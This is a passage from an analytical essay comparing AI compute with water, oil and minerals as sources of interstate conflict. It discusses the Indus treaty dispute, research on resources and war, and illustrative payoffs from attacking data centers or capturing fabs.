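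The dispute has since continued in court and at the United Nations. In August 2025 a tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague issued its interpretation of the treaty. A year later it ruled that the treaty remained fully in force and limited construction at India's Ratle hydroelectric plant, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). India rejects the court's authority. A neutral expert appointed by the World Bank is due to decide by July 2027 whether India's plants comply with the treaty. Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, a Pakistani diplomat told the Security Council that India was trying to "weaponize water", and India's ambassador called the accusation propaganda.

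Homer-Dixon's column listed the Indus among the rivers where war was unlikely, because the stronger country is upstream. The dispute has fit that judgment so far, since India has used the river for pressure and Pakistan has gone to court. But the column predates Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests. A weaker downstream country with nuclear weapons can threaten far more damage than Bangladesh, the column's example of a country that can only plead.

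India's leverage is also limited by how much water it can store. The treaty allowed it to store up to 3.6 million acre-feet on the western rivers, which carry about 135 million a year. Even full use of that allowance would hold back only about ten days of average flow. India can disrupt planting by changing when water arrives, but it cannot yet withhold a season's supply. It is building more canals and dams, though Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, judges that large-scale storage or diversion is still years away. The United States faces no such limit with AI chips, because Nvidia can sell the chips it may not sell to China to other customers.

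### What the list misses about water

Like Le Billon's scheme, the seven properties leave out who is upstream. Upstream position matters in a supply chain too, because ASML can stop a fab from expanding by withholding machines, and the fab has no comparable way to stop ASML.

The list also omits how cheap water is for its weight. Large plants can turn seawater into fresh water for about 50 cents per cubic meter, so the cost of a $10 billion war would buy 20 billion cubic meters, over a third of Egypt's yearly share of the Nile. Desalinated water is too expensive for most farming, but a dry country can import grain instead. Growing a tonne of wheat takes more than 1,000 tonnes of water, so wheat imports replace a great deal of irrigation. Water's low rating for substitutability is therefore accurate for a farmer but too pessimistic for a country.

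Treaties matter too. Governments have signed more than 650 agreements on shared fresh water since 1948 (Turgul 2024). Among basins with many dams, Yoffe and colleagues found that relations averaged +4.2 on their scale where the countries had a treaty and +2.5 where they had none. Relations in the three years before a treaty were no better than usual, which suggests the gap isn't just a result of friendlier countries signing more treaties. The evidence is still fairly weak, because Yoffe and colleagues compared averages without a formal statistical test.

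Their explanation is that conflict becomes more likely when a basin changes faster than its institutions can adapt. A large new dam can cause this, as can a new border across a river that one government used to manage. Relations over water were worse in regions where the British Empire or the Soviet Union had recently broken up. By this standard, compute looks more prone to conflict than water, because its supply is growing fast and no treaty divides chips between China and the United States.

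### How well resources predict conflict

Researchers have found little evidence that resources in general make civil war more likely. Rigterink (2010), in *Natural resources and civil conflict*, describes an analysis that tried every combination of four variables from a list of 88, including six measures of resource wealth. None of the six was reliably related to war. A common measure, resource exports as a share of national income, can also mislead. Factories may leave a country when war threatens, while mines stay, so a high resource share can be a result of approaching war rather than its cause.

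Two newer meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, agree on this point. *A meta-analysis of natural resources and conflict* (William O'Brochta, 2019) covered 69 studies and found no overall relationship between natural resources and conflict. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin, 2021) pooled 46 natural experiments and found that changes in commodity prices did not, on average, change the likelihood of civil conflict.

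The average combines opposite effects, however. Blair and colleagues found that higher prices for crops that need a lot of labor reduced conflict, probably because farm work then paid better than fighting. Higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig by hand increased conflict. This is good evidence for sorting resources by their properties, and it applies directly to coltan. It is less certain which types of diamonds matter. Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore linked riverbed diamonds to conflict, but Rigterink cites another study that links pipe diamonds to civil conflict in general.

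There is much less research on wars between states. *Scarcity and Abundance Revisited*, by Mildner, Lauster and Wodni, reports one count of 363 political conflicts in 2010, many of them nonviolent. Resources were an issue in 80 of these, 50 within states and 30 between them. They were the only issue in seven. Jeff Colgan's *Fueling the Fire* (2013) linked between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil. He described eight such links, including conquest and the way oil money can protect an aggressive leader from opposition at home.

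Caselli and colleagues found that the risk of conflict was three times as high when oil lay near a border, but the initial risk is small, so most such neighbors remain at peace. None of these studies includes fabs or data centers. The closest parallel to a fab is an industrial plant in a conquered country, which appears only in case studies.

### Two weaknesses of the list

Researchers partly drew up the list from the cases it explains. Ross and Le Billon had already seen the wars in Angola, Colombia and Liberia when they chose which properties mattered, so the list's fit with those wars proves little. Rigterink reports the same complaint about the statistical work, in which researchers often found a correlation first and thought of a mechanism afterwards. Seven properties with three ratings each allow 3<sup>7</sup>, or 2,187, profiles. With only eight resources to explain, someone looking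 back can nearly always find a property that fits.

The ratings for data centers have this problem too, because their obstructability became obvious after Iran had hit Amazon's buildings. Blair and colleagues' meta-analysis is a better test because it covers many countries and price changes that the original case studies did not. Researchers have run tests of that kind on concentration and lootability, at least for civil wars, and some on fixity for wars between states. The case for the other properties depends more on theory and a few famous examples, such as Japan's oil in 1941.

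The second weakness is that the list rates resources but not the countries involved. Identical data centers in Abu Dhabi and Lisbon would get the same seven ratings, but Iran has threatened the one in Abu Dhabi because the Emirates are within range and host American forces. Chinese rare-earth refineries rate high on concentration and obstructability, but an attack on them would mean war with a nuclear power. Alliances can deter some attackers and give others a reason to strike an ally's territory.

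Earlier disputes may matter more than any property of the resource itself. Yoffe and colleagues tested possible causes of good or bad relations over water. The overall friendliness of a country's relations explained 12 percent of the differences between countries, more than twice as much as any other factor in their regressions. Fresh water per person in a basin explained about 1 percent. Most of the variation remains unexplained. Kikuta's finding that oil discoveries raised the risk of conflict only where neighbors had competing claims also suggests that earlier disputes matter.

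### Changing two doubtful ratings

Two of the ratings for compute could easily be wrong. The medium rating for substitutability is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the upper end a country short of chips could soon catch up with existing models. The medium rating for military convertibility would be too low if AI took over AI research or if hacking became decisive in war.

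The earlier formula, in which an attacker gains *wV* from destroying a site, shows how much these ratings matter. Suppose again that the owner's loss, *V*, is $10 billion and that each dollar of it is worth 10 cents to the attacker, so *w* is 0.1. High convertibility might raise *w* to 0.5, because the attacker would also be removing a military threat. Good substitutes might cut *V* to $2 billion. The numbers are invented and leave out the cost of the strike and any retaliation.

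| Attacker's gain from destroying a data center | Medium convertibility | High convertibility |
|---|---|---|
| Medium substitutability | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| High substitutability | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |

The conclusion about denial therefore depends heavily on both ratings. If only convertibility is higher, sabotage or a strike becomes attractive even to a country not yet at war. If both are higher, the changes cancel out, because destroying hardware does little to slow a rival that can easily replace it.

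The conclusions about export controls and smuggling depend mostly on substitutability. If Chinese companies had good substitutes, they would stop paying extra for smuggled chips, and Washington would lose most of its leverage. If the substitutes were poor, as they might be if Huawei still cannot get enough memory, both Washington's leverage and the price of a smuggled chip would rise. High convertibility would make governments on both sides care more about the controls but would not make the controls work better.

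The conclusion about capture is harder to change. Good substitutes make a fab less valuable to an invader. High convertibility makes it more valuable, but with the figures above, an invader that could use only a tenth of the fabs' value would not break even until that value rose fivefold to 50 (0.6 × 50 × 0.1 = 3). This assumes the war still costs only 3, and a war with the United States over Taiwan would almost certainly cost more.
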